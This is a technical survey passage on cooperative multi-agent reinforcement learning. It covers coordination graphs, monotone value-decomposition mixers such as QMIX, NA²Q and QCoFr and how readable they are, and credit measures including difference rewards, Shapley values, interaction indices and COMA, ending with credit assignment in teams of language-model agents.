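A graph with every pair can still miss a three-way interaction. If three robots earn 1 when an odd number of them act and 0 otherwise, the reward is a three-input parity, so under uniform play all three pair tables are constant. A table over all three actions, with eight entries, would represent the reward exactly.

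Kok and Vlassis note that one can always replace a larger term with pairs by adding an artificial agent. For the parity game, this agent would have eight actions, one for each joint action of the robots, and three pair tables would force its choice to agree with theirs. The new graph would contain only pairs, but it would have 56 entries to read instead of eight, with 8 for the artificial agent and 16 in each pair table.

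### Learned, sparse and larger graphs

Most later work tries to find better edges or to go beyond pairs. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) observes that nearly all methods specify the graph by hand, use a simple rule such as distance, or learn it from the agents' experience. *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a graph for a battle with 64 agents, where covering every pair would take 2,016 tables. In an example episode, the method grouped agents by their side of the battlefield without being told to, and kept many edges within groups and few between them. Such a graph could help a reader see which agents coordinate with each other, but the groups changed as agents were eliminated, so the reader has to check it again as the battle develops.

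Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep a term for every pair of agents and split each pair's value into two tables, one for the task and one for a constraint such as avoiding collisions. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the constraint counts. In their illustration, one action scores 10 for the task and −5 for the constraint, and another scores 9 and −1. At $\lambda = 0$ the first action scores higher, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ the totals are 7.5 and 8.5, so the second does. A reader can see that the constraint caused the change, which a single combined table would not show. With ten agents, the split doubles the number of tables from 45 to 90.

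In navigation tasks with three to ten agents, the method achieved better combinations of task reward and safety than QMIX and deep coordination graphs. Its theory assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and that each agent chooses its action from its own state alone. Under these conditions, the long-run value splits exactly into pair terms. Message passing breaks the second condition because it makes each agent's choice depend on the others' states, so the learned tables are approximations.

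Other successors give up the tables. *Deep implicit coordination graphs*, for example, use learned attention weights to mix information between agents. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such networks can feed the result directly into a policy or value estimate, bypassing the sum of pair terms. An attention weight may indicate that one agent affects another, but it does not give the value of any pair of actions. *HySTAR* (2026) uses terms for larger groups, but in the *critic*, the network that evaluates the agents during training. The critic does not choose actions, so its terms describe the critic's evaluation of the team, not the resulting policies.

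In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) argue that pair terms are too weak for many tasks and that terms over more agents quickly become intractable. Their method lets a network relate all the agents' possible actions to one another before the agents choose. In one test, each of six agents sees a private number, and the team succeeds only if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act. Their method succeeded 95.7% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a deep coordination graph and 23.2% for QMIX.

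But pair terms could solve this task every time. One solution adds 1.5 for each agent that acts and subtracts 1 for each pair in which the agent with the lower number acts. Acting then adds 1.5 for the agent with the highest number, 0.5 for the next and −0.5 or less for the rest, so only the right two act. A deep coordination graph can represent these terms because their inputs include both agents' observations. The 45.0% is therefore due to what the graph learned from the reward, as in the Platonia dilemma, and not to a limit on the policies that pair terms can represent.

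### What the agents have to communicate

VDN's agents don't need to communicate after training. With pair terms, an agent's best action depends on its neighbours' choices, so the team needs a central controller or the agents must exchange messages at every step. For the eight hunters, one round of max-plus takes 56 messages of six numbers each, and the agents may run several rounds before each action. Kok and Vlassis mention that every agent could instead run the whole computation itself, but this requires all of them to have the same information.

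Messages may not be enough to coordinate the robots if several joint actions are equally good. When one parcel needs exactly one robot, max-plus gives each robot the same total, 1, for fetching and for waiting. If both break the tie in favour of fetching, they block each other. One of them has to choose first and tell the other.

Ding and colleagues turn this into a general method in which agents choose in a fixed order and each knows the actions of certain earlier agents. They prove that, for a team with a coordination graph, it is enough for each agent to know the actions of all earlier agents that share an edge with it or with any later agent. If no agent can then improve its rule for responding to those actions, the joint policy is optimal.

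In the three-agent line, agent 2 needs to know agent 1's action, and agent 3 needs to know agent 2's. With that information, the other two follow if agent 1 switches from action 1 to action 0, and the reward rises from 1.2 to 2. If agents 1 and 3 both choose before agent 2 without knowing each other's action, the team can get stuck at 1.2, because when agent 1 switches alone, agent 2 can match only one of its neighbours and the reward falls to at most 1. The pair tables are the same in both cases, so to predict what the team will do, a reader also needs to know which agents share their actions with which others.

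## Pair terms over agents' values: NA²Q and QCoFr

A coordination graph can represent any interaction between two agents' actions, but its agents have to exchange messages before they act. Other methods keep VDN's simpler approach, where each agent picks the action that maximizes its own utility, and put the interactions into the mixer. Their pair terms take two agents' utilities instead of their actions, which changes the interactions they can show.

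### QMIX: a monotone mixer

QMIX replaces VDN's sum with a small neural network. In each situation it computes the joint value as follows:

1. Each agent's own network gives a utility for the action that the agent took.
2. Separate networks, called *hypernetworks*, take the full state as input and produce the mixer's weights. An absolute value makes every weight non-negative.
3. The mixer combines the utilities using these weights, adds constants, applies a nonlinear function and combines the results into $Q_{tot}$.

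Because the weights are non-negative, $Q_{tot}$ never falls when an agent's utility rises. This guarantees IGM, as VDN's sum does. The state affects the mixer only through the weights and constants. If it were an ordinary input, $Q_{tot}$ would also have to rise with every number in the state.

*QMIX* uses a two-step game to show the gain over summing the agents' values. In the first step, one agent chooses which of two games the pair will play next. One game always gives a reward of 7. The table shows the rewards for the other, along with the joint values that VDN and QMIX learned from random play.

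| Joint action | True payoff | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first action | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| One agent chooses each action | 1 | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| Both choose the second action | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN estimates the best payoff at 6.51 instead of 8, so its agents choose the safe game and earn 7. QMIX's agents earn 8. The mixed difference is 8 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 6, so the actions interact strongly, but without a crossover, because the second action is better whatever the partner does.

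*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the same work, also considers the game with a payoff of 2 instead of 0 when both agents choose the first action. Each agent's best action now depends on its partner's. The closest monotone fit under uniform play assigns 8 to the best joint action and 1.33, the average of 2, 1 and 1, to each of the others. The team still chooses the best joint action, but the fit no longer shows that the first action is better for an agent whose partner also chooses it.

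The agents' contributions in QMIX are hard to separate because they pass through shared hidden units. However, Rashid and colleagues plotted the mixers they had trained on StarCraft II battles and found that the joint value was surprisingly close to a linear function of the agents' utilities. On a map with two agents against 64 enemies, it curved noticeably only near the end of the 53-step battle. On a map with eight agents, they saw no clear curvature at any point.

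They then removed the nonlinear function from the mixer but kept its two layers, so in any given state it could compute only a weighted sum. This version recovered most of QMIX's performance on three maps. A single-layer weighted sum did worse on two of them, although it can represent the same functions. Most of QMIX's advantage over VDN on these maps therefore came from its use of the state and from being easier to train, and little came from interactions between utilities.

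### NA²Q: curves and surfaces over utilities

Liu and colleagues wanted a mixer that people could read term by term. They start from the Taylor expansion of $Q_{tot}$ in the agents' utilities, which has terms for single utilities, products of two utilities, and so on up to the product of all of them. NA²Q replaces these products with small neural networks and stops at pairs:

$$Q_{tot} = f_0(s) + \sum_i \alpha_i f_i(Q_i) + \sum_{i<j} \alpha_{ij} f_{ij}(Q_i,Q_j).$$

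This is a GA²M with utilities as its inputs, except that it includes every pair and its weights change with the situation. The number of terms grows from six for a team of three to 55 for a team of ten. The networks that compute the curves $f_i$ and surfaces $f_{ij}$ have hidden layers of eight and four units. Their weights are non-negative, so the joint value rises with each utility, as in QMIX.

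An attention mechanism computes the credits $\alpha$ from the state and a summary of each agent's history, using a softmax so that they are positive and sum to 1 over all terms. Each term adds its credit times the height of its curve or surface to the joint value.

NA²Q also produces a mask for each agent, with a number between 0 and 1 for each part of its observation. Liu and colleagues interpret high values as the places where the agent is looking. The network that produces the mask learns to keep the masked observation close to the original while keeping the mask small. For a single observed number $o$ with mask value $m$, this means minimising

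$$(1-m)^2 o^2 + m.$$

If $m$ could vary freely, the best choice would be $1 - 1/(2o^2)$, or 0 when $|o|$ is below about 0.71. The mask would then highlight values with large magnitudes, whether or not the agent uses them to choose its action. The real mask can depart from this formula because the network that summarises the history also learns from the team's reward through the credits. In one battle, the mask on a unit's health rose when that unit took damage, the opposite of what the formula predicts. But the agent's utilities don't depend on the mask, so a highlighted region is not direct evidence of why the agent acted.

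### Tests on foraging and StarCraft

Liu and colleagues compared NA²Q with nine other value-decomposition methods, using five training runs per method. In the foraging tasks, three or four agents move around a 10×10 grid and see the 5×5 area around them. Each agent and each food item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. NA²Q learned faster than VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. It did slightly better than one attention-based method and about the same as two others.

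The other test used 12 StarCraft maps. NA²Q ranked at or near the top on all of them, and its advantage was clearest on the hardest. On 6h_vs_8z, where six agents fight eight enemies, almost none of the other methods learned an effective strategy.

The researchers varied the largest group of agents that a term could cover. On three of the harder maps, performance improved from single agents to pairs and from pairs to triples. They still kept to pairs because people can't easily visualise larger terms. Removing the attention mechanism reduced performance noticeably, while replacing the summaries of the agents' histories with the state reduced it slightly.

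These results show that a mixer made of visible terms can perform competitively with opaque ones. They are weaker evidence that the pair terms describe real interactions, because extra terms can also make a mixer easier to train, as the extra linear layer did in QMIX.

### Interactions between utilities and between actions

NA²Q's non-negative weights limit what its heat maps can show. Because the mixer rises with each agent's utility, each agent's ranking of its actions stays the same whatever its partners do. The mixer therefore can't represent a crossover interaction between actions, just as a monotone link function can't.

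The narrow aisle has such a crossover. The true values are 6 if only A fetches, 4 if only B fetches, 3 if both wait and 2 if both fetch. Under uniform play, the closest monotone fit ranks fetching higher for A and waiting higher for B. It predicts 6 if only A fetches and 3 for every other joint action. NA²Q can approximate this fit arbitrarily closely. The fit explains 77% of the variance in value, compared with 29% for a plain sum, and NA²Q's pair surface correctly shows that A's fetching helps only when B waits.

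But if B fetches, the fit gives both of A's actions the same value, although A's fetching would reduce the team's value from 4 to 2. A reader would conclude that A's fetching is sometimes useless, but not that it is sometimes harmful. A table with a value for each pair of actions, as in a coordination graph, would show the harm directly.

NA²Q has a further limit that monotonicity alone doesn't impose. Its networks use a nonlinear function called ELU, whose slope never decreases as its input grows. Suppose one hidden unit receives the utilities of A and B. Raising A's utility increases the unit's input by the same amount whatever B's utility is, but when B's utility is higher, the increase starts from a higher input, where the slope is at least as steep. A's better action therefore adds at least as much when B also takes its better action as when B doesn't. Adding such units with non-negative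 weights, or passing the result through another ELU, preserves this property.

The pair surfaces can therefore show that two agents' good actions reinforce each other, but they cannot show that one makes the other redundant. Suppose a plant earns 10 if at least one of two robots repairs a pump, and repairs cost nothing. The true values for two, one and no repairs are 10, 10 and 0, so the mixed difference is −10. There is no reversal, because repairing never hurts. Under uniform play, the closest fit NA²Q can make is a sum of individual terms with no interaction, which gives values of 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5. This fit overestimates the value of two repairs and doesn't show that the second repair adds nothing.

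For the same reason, the curves can steepen but never level off. QMIX's mixer also uses ELU, so it has the same restriction, even though both papers about it state that the mixer can approximate any monotone function. Rashid and colleagues also tried tanh, which can level off. The learned mixers became more curved, but performance improved slightly at most. The restriction therefore seems to reduce performance very little on those maps, but it could hide a great deal in a task where agents can do each other's work.

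Agents trained with NA²Q can still react to each other over time. If A sees B enter the aisle, A's utilities at the next step can favour waiting. That reaction comes from the recurrent network that computes A's utilities, which has a 64-number memory, and the curves do not explain this network. The pair surface shows only how the mixer combines the resulting utilities.

### What the credits and contributions mean

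In one foraging example, agents 1 and 2 had credits of 0.02 and 0.03, while the term for the pair had 0.10. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two had learned to cooperate on the food. The pair's credit was high compared with those of its two members, but average at best among all the terms. Credits sum to 1, so the average is 0.10 with four agents (ten terms) and about 0.17 with three (six terms).

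A credit is also hard to interpret without the height of the term it multiplies. A credit of 0.10 on a surface with a height of 2 adds 0.2 to the joint value, as does a credit of 0.02 on a curve with a height of 10.

Comparing the products of credit and height does not fully solve the problem. Because the credits sum to 1, raising every curve and surface by 1 adds 1 to the joint value, and lowering the offset $f_0$ by 1 cancels this. No prediction changes, but each term's contribution grows by its own credit. Suppose one term has credit 0.5 and height 1, and another has credit 0.1 and height 6. They contribute 0.5 and 0.6 before the shift and 1.0 and 0.7 after it, so their order reverses. Such a shift can also change a contribution's sign.

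In one frame of a battle between three agents and five enemies, agent 2 is *kiting*, or leading enemies around while staying out of their reach. Its contribution is 1.089, and Liu and colleagues describe its role as essential. But over many battles, most of agent 2's contributions are negative. Liu and colleagues suggest that kiting got it killed earlier, so more of its recorded steps come from after its death. That may be right, but the zero point is arbitrary, so a negative contribution doesn't show that an agent harmed the team.

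NA²Q has no purification step, so its division between single agents and pairs is also arbitrary within a situation, as in any GA²M without one. The non-negative weights don't determine the division, so a large pair contribution may consist mostly of what the two agents would add separately.

A reader can safely compare how the joint value changes when an agent switches from one action to another in the same situation, because this change doesn't depend on the zero point or on how the value is split among the terms.

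Liu and colleagues also tested whether the curves are stable. They trained ten models from different random starts on the same three-agent map, recorded 32 battles with each, and plotted the agents' contributions against their utilities. The curves had a standard deviation of 0.124, on plots where agent 2's axis runs from −2 to 2. This result makes it less likely that the curves are an accident of one run.

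However, the plots omit some of what a reader would rely on, because they show the three single-agent curves but none of the pair surfaces, where the ambiguity is greatest. The non-negative weights force all ten versions to rise, which limits how much they can disagree. Each plotted curve is also an average over situations with different credits, which hides differences in steepness. If an agent's credit varies between 0.02 and 0.20, its curve is ten times as steep in some situations as in others.

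In *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025) propose a mixer that computes credits through a *concept bottleneck*, a layer that represents the situation in human-level concepts. This layer could help explain why a credit changed, but it would not by itself determine the zero point of the contributions or separate a pair's effect from the effects of its members.

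### QCoFr: interactions from continued fractions

Adding terms for larger groups to NA²Q quickly becomes impractical, because a team of ten has 1,023 possible groups, counting single agents. Xu and colleagues avoid listing the groups by using continued fractions. Their method, QCoFr, builds its mixer from units called *ladders*. A ladder of depth $d$ computes

$$\cfrac{1}{w_1 \cdot Q + \cfrac{1}{w_2 \cdot Q + \cfrac{1}{\ddots + \cfrac{1}{w_d \cdot Q}}}},$$

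where $Q$ is the list of all the agents' utilities and each $w_k \cdot Q$ is a weighted sum of them. For ten agents, a ladder of depth 6 has 60 weights. Each additional agent adds one weight per level, so the cost grows linearly with the size of the team.

Puri, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2025) introduced the design in *CoFrNets* and proved that combinations of such fractions can approximate a very wide class of functions. On seven tabular, text and image datasets, their networks matched or significantly outperformed other interpretable models and ordinary neural networks.

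QCoFr sums several ladders, each with its own credit. As in NA²Q, a softmax computes the credits from the state and information about the agents' histories. QCoFr compresses each history into a short code that should retain what predicts the agent's best action and discard the rest.

Xu and colleagues tested QCoFr on two foraging tasks, six StarCraft maps and three maps from a newer version of the benchmark that randomises the units and their starting positions. They compared it with nine methods, including NA²Q, over five runs each. QCoFr was competitive on foraging, best on almost all the original maps and clearly best on the three newer ones. NA²Q improved when they gave it the same compressed histories that QCoFr uses, but it still trailed QCoFr on three of the hardest maps, so the mixer seems to account for part of the advantage.

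They also tested a purely additive version of the mixer, in which each ladder receives only one agent's utility. It did much worse, especially on 6h_vs_8z, and they conclude that complex tasks require explicit interactions. But the comparison doesn't isolate interactions, because the additive version has to build its curves from reciprocals, which may be hard to train. Interactions may still be necessary on 6h_vs_8z, though Rashid and colleagues found that a weighted sum could do nearly as well as QMIX on three other maps. A comparison with ordinary additive curves, such as those of NA²Q without its pairs, would better separate the effect of removing interactions from the effect of using reciprocals.

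### Depth and the order of interaction

According to Xu and colleagues, a ladder's depth sets the largest group of agents whose interaction it can represent. Depth 2 did much better than depth 1 on two maps. On 6h_vs_8z, performance peaked at depth 6, and they attribute the decline at greater depths to fitting spurious interactions. The map has six agents, so the peak seems to match the size of the team.

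But the formula doesn't limit the number of agents in an interaction this way. At depth 1 with two agents and weights of 1, the ladder computes $1/(Q_1+Q_2)$. If each utility can be 1 or 2, the values are 1/2 when both are low, 1/3 when one is high and 1/4 when both are high. The mixed difference is $1/4 - 1/3 - 1/3 + 1/2 = 1/12$, which isn't zero, so the agents already interact at depth 1. With three agents, the same formula also contains a three-way interaction.

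The proof in the appendix replaces the utilities with a single variable $z = 1/Q$ and shows that a fraction of depth $d$ matches a power series in $z$ up to the $d$-th power. This does not show how many agents a term involves, since a term such as $Q_1^3$ has a high power but involves only one agent. The depth experiments therefore show how flexible the mixer should be for each map, not how many agents have to coordinate there.

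One of the maps where depth 2 helped has only two agents. Depth 1 can already represent an interaction between them, so the improvement probably has another cause, such as the awkward shape of a single reciprocal.

### Whether QCoFr is monotone

To guarantee IGM, QCoFr computes each reciprocal as $1/\max(|z|,\delta)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum at that level plus the result from the level below, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Xu and colleagues state that this satisfies IGM because the output is never negative, but the output still falls as $z$ increases beyond $\delta$. In the depth-1 example, the agents' highest utilities produce the lowest joint value, 1/4.

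At depth 2, the ladder's output can rise and then fall as the agents' utilities increase. Suppose two agents each have utilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for their two actions, and all weights are 1. If $q$ is the sum of the utilities of their chosen actions, the ladder gives $q/(q^2+1)$.

| Utilities of the two agents | Sum | Joint value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
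| 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.45 |

Each agent's higher-utility action helps if the partner takes its lower-utility one and hurts otherwise. NA²Q can't represent this crossover. But agents that act separately would both choose 0.8 and get 0.45 instead of the available 0.50, which is the failure IGM is supposed to prevent.

QCoFr's appendices prove bounds for the compressed histories and the result about depth, but not that the mixer is monotone. The code may enforce monotonicity with a constraint that the paper's formula omits. If it does, QCoFr can't show crossovers either. If it doesn't, QCoFr's terms can include crossovers, but the agents can't reliably act on them without searching together for the best joint action.

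Xu and colleagues also trained a version without the IGM requirement on three maps and got similar or slightly better results. This would be unsurprising if the original mixer was not monotone, or if these maps rarely require an agent to reverse its choice because of a partner's simultaneous action. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and Tang, 2025) argues that monotone mixers have limited expressive power, while looser ways of ensuring IGM make the algorithms more complex.

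### Coalition scores

To interpret a trained mixer, Xu and colleagues rewrite the ladders as a sum of products of utilities and treat each product's coefficient as the weight of the coalition of agents whose utilities it multiplies. They picked out a moment in a battle of five agents against six enemies when agents 3, 4 and 5 were firing at the same enemy. Using ladders of depth 2, they report scores of 3.884 for agents 3 and 4, 3.339 for agents 3 and 5, and 0.552 for agent 1, which was retreating with little health left.

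The order is plausible, but the numbers are hard to derive from the formula. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two weighted sums in a ladder of depth 2. Expanding it around zero gives

$$\frac{1}{a + 1/b} = b - ab^2 + a^2b^3 - \cdots.$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are linear in the utilities, so the expansion has only terms of odd degree, and the coefficient of $Q_3Q_4$ is zero. A score of 3.884 must come from a different calculation, such as an expansion around another point, in which case it would depend on the point chosen.

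Coefficients for single agents also have different units from coefficients for pairs. Multiplying every utility by 10 and dividing every ladder weight by 10 changes neither the joint value nor any agent's choice, but it divides a single agent's coefficient by 10 and a pair's by 100. If the scores are coefficients of this kind, agent 1's 0.552 would become 0.055 and the pair's 3.884 would become 0.039, so agent 1 would score higher than the pair. Comparing two pairs is safer than comparing a pair with an individual, provided that all the agents' utilities have the same scale.

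Larger coalitions also take longer to read, even though the ladders still take little compute. Five agents form 30 groups of one to four members, and ten agents would form 385. For ladders of depth 4, Xu and colleagues show only the five groups with the highest weights, most of which have more than two members.

### The evidence that people can read these mixers

Liu and colleagues argue that explanations fitted after training take a lot of computation, are unstable and often misrepresent the agents. NA²Q's plots display the same terms the mixer uses to compute the joint value. In the paper's StarCraft frames, an agent that runs away from its teammates contributes less than they do. Pair contributions are close to zero when agents do not work together, and the highest comes from agents 1 and 3 when they surround an enemy. The utilities that QMIX learns for the same map are nearly equal across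 agents, so they show little about what each agent is doing.

Xu and colleagues make a similar case with another battle. Agent 2 leads four enemies away and has the highest individual score, 1.337, while agents 1 and 3 kill the remaining enemy and have the highest pair score. Later, agent 3 draws two enemies away, and the scores shift towards agent 3 and towards the pair of agents 1 and 2. The scores follow a change of roles over time, which would be harder to explain by chance than a match in a single frame. They also found that utilities for the same observation vary more among QCoFr's agents than among those of VDN or QMIX. This suggests that QCoFr's agents specialise more, but it doesn't show that a reader can tell why.

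All this evidence comes from frames and episodes that the researchers selected and interpreted with both the scores and the behaviour in view. They can explain a high score as fighting if the agent is near the enemy, or as luring enemies away if it is distant. Neither paper counts how often the scores match the behaviour across all battles, or asks people to predict behaviour from the scores alone. Liu and colleagues have published their code with commands for both benchmarks, so other researchers could run such a test on NA²Q.

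## Contribution, credit and interaction

NA²Q's credits are weights on the terms of a mixer, so they depend on how training happened to divide the joint value. Game theory and earlier work on learning teams define an agent's contribution by what the team would earn in other circumstances. Several such definitions exist, and they can assign different contributions to the same agent.

Let $v(S)$ be what a group $S$ of agents earns when only its members take part, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$.

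### Three definitions of a contribution

An agent's *main effect* is the average difference its participation makes, given how often its teammates participate. VDN's implicit credit is also a main effect, but of the agent's choice of action rather than its participation.

The *difference reward* compares the team's actual reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had been absent, or had taken a default action $c_i$, while everyone else acted as before:

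$$D_i = r(s, a) - r\big(s, (a_{-i}, c_i)\big),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the idea to Wolpert and Tumer. The default matters. When A fetches and B waits in the narrow aisle, A's difference reward is 6 − 3 = 3 if the default is waiting and 0 if it is fetching. When the default is absence, the difference reward is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, where $N$ is the whole team.

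The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, imagines that the agents join the team one at a time in random order, and averages what agent $i$ adds when it joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$. As *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains, this rule is the only one under which the shares add up to the team's total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never adds anything gets zero, and adding two games together adds their shares.

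### Three teams that each earn 1

Suppose two robots earn a joint reward of 1. In an additive team, each delivers half the parcels. In a complementary team, they have to lift a crate together. In a redundant team, either could do the whole job alone.

| | Additive | Complementary | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
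| Loss if one agent leaves | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Each agent joins first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its Shapley value is the average of what it earns alone and what it adds to its partner. That average is (0 + 1)/2 in the complementary team and (1 + 0)/2 in the redundant one, so a reader cannot tell from the Shapley values alone which team would still succeed after losing a robot.

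The last row is the mixed difference, $I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) calls a positive value synergy and a negative one redundancy. Rearranging the average gives

$$\phi_i = v(\{i\}) + \tfrac{1}{2} I,$$

so the Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two agents.

If an agent's partner takes part with probability $q$, the main effect of the agent taking part is $v(\{i\}) + qI$, which equals the difference reward at $q = 1$ and the Shapley value at $q = 1/2$. In larger teams, the Shapley value is the main effect averaged over $q$ from 0 to 1, with each teammate taking part independently with probability $q$. For two agents, the three definitions agree at every $q$ only if there is no interaction.

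In the narrow aisle, the Shapley value can have the wrong sign for the situation at hand. If waiting is the default and both robots fetch, the team's value falls from 3 to 2. A's Shapley value is +0.5, the average of its effect when B waits (+3) and when B fetches (−2), and B's is −1.5. A therefore gets positive credit, although the team would have earned 4 instead of 2 if A had waited while B fetched.

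Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that if the agents interact at all, no choice of one number per agent can make every group's value equal the sum of its members' numbers. In the complementary team, both numbers would have to be 0, because neither agent earns anything alone, but they would also have to add up to 1.

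An alternative is to record what each agent adds to every possible group of teammates. This keeps all the interactions, but it takes 5,120 numbers for a team of ten.

### Interaction indices

With more than two agents, the mixed difference for a pair depends on who else is present. The *Shapley interaction index*, which *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) takes from Grabisch and Roubens (1999), averages it over groups of the other agents:

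$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(S),$$

where $\Delta_{ij}v(S)$ is what $i$ adds to the group when $j$ has also joined $S$, minus what $i$ adds to $S$ without $j$.

For two agents the only term is $S = \varnothing$, which gives the 0, +1 and −1 in the table.

The index does not split the team's result into parts that add up to the total. In the complementary team, the two Shapley values and the index add up to 2, but the team earns only 1. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls this a critical caveat. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines a version that adds up to the total. For two agents, its terms are what each agent earns alone and the interaction between them, which gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for the complementary team and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the redundant team.

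Averaging over groups can also hide an interaction among three agents. In three-input parity, again, the team earns 1 if an odd number of its agents take part. For any pair, the mixed difference is −2 without the third agent and +2 with it. These average to zero, so all three pairwise indices are zero. Each agent's Shapley value is 1/3. An additive team whose members earn 1/3 each has the same Shapley values and indices.

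### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Computing difference rewards usually takes a simulator that can replay a step with one action changed. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided this by training a critic to estimate the joint value $Q(s,a)$. Their method, COMA, also needs no default action, because it compares an agent's action with the average over that agent's own policy $\pi_i$:

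$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')\big).$$

Suppose A fetches half the time in the narrow aisle. If B fetches, A's average is (2 + 4)/2 = 3, so COMA scores fetching at 2 − 3 = −1. If B waits, the average is 4.5 and fetching scores +1.5. The training signal responds to the interaction by changing sign with B's action, as it should. If B also fetches half the time, the two scores average +0.25. This is half of A's main effect of +0.5, because COMA compares fetching with A's average behaviour instead of with waiting. However, COMA's critic is an ordinary network with no pair term that a person could read.

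Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four maps of the original StarCraft, with three to five units per side, and ran each method 35 times. COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles. An otherwise similar version that subtracted the estimated value of the state, instead of the counterfactual average, won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. The 95% intervals overlap on three of the four maps, but COMA learned faster. On the fourth map, where COMA won 47%, a simple hand-written rule won 63%.

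### SHAQ's Shapley-based values

*SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) extends the Shapley value to tasks with many steps. It defines an agent's value as what the agent adds to a group's best long-run reward by joining, averaged over the orders in which agents could join. In practice, SHAQ learns a sum of agents' terms, as VDN does, but multiplies an agent's term by a learned factor whenever the agent does not take its highest-scoring action. A network computes this factor from the agent's score and the average scores of randomly sampled groups of teammates.

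These groups exist only in the calculation. The environment always runs with the full team, so the training data never include what a smaller group would earn. If both agents always took part, the three teams in the table would produce identical records.

The theory also assumes that two separate groups earn at least as much after merging as they earned in total apart. The redundant team violates this, since it earns 1 together and its members would earn 2 in total apart. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025), a later paper in the same line of work, states its stability result for convex games, which also exclude redundancy.

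In the hunting task with eight predators, SHAQ gave two agents that were capturing a prey together values of 4.29 and 4.06. Two agents that were next to a prey but did not try to capture it had 3.29 and 3.12, and two that were far away had 2.47 and 2.84. The order is sensible, and the near-equal values at the capture match the theory, under which all agents that act optimally get equal credit, whatever their roles. For the same reason, a reader can't tell from the values that the capture required both agents.

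SHAQ learned the hunting task at every penalty tested. It also did best on five of the six harder StarCraft II maps in the main comparison, losing to a version of Weighted QMIX on 6h_vs_8z.

### Credit in teams of language models

Researchers now apply these measures to teams of language models, where one model might plan, another write code and a third test it. Most of this work reports a single number per agent or per message.

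*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents on four benchmarks in two ways, by removing one agent at a time and by computing Shapley values. The two rankings mostly agreed, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on how the researchers altered the agents. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50. Two of the five WorkBench agents have the same role, handling customer records and email, and adding the second brings no further gain. Removal therefore gives most agents a score near zero, while the Shapley value credits them for what they add to smaller groups.

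The disagreement is a sign of redundancy, but neither ranking shows which pair is redundant. An interaction index would show this without extra runs, because an exact Shapley calculation already needs the value of every group.

Lu and colleagues also found that an agent's importance depends on whether one replaces its model or removes the agent. In a medical team, replacing the models behind three agents raised an ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing diagnostic accuracy, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. Asking a language model to imagine the removal used fewer resources but was unreliable. In a crafting game, its predictions disagreed with the actual outcome in 30% to 52% of cases.

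Other methods use single numbers to train the agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) states the full Shapley formula but approximates it by removing one agent at a time. In the three teams above, this would give credits of 0.5, 1 and 0, whereas the Shapley value is 0.5 in all three, so a "Shapley-based" credit may be a difference reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses removal, to stop one of two agents from relying on the other's work. This method often improved mathematical reasoning, though the gains varied between models and datasets. In a redundant team, it would give both agents zero credit even though either could do the whole job.

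*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to a message by replacing it with an alternative, letting the later agents continue from there, and comparing the final rewards. This is possible because the record of a text-based team can contain everything its agents read. With four continuations per alternative, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a learned critic. A two-agent team trained this way scored 8.28 points higher on a mathematics benchmark than one trained with the stronger of two existing methods. A message's credit includes its effect on later agents, but the method doesn't report that effect as a separate interaction.

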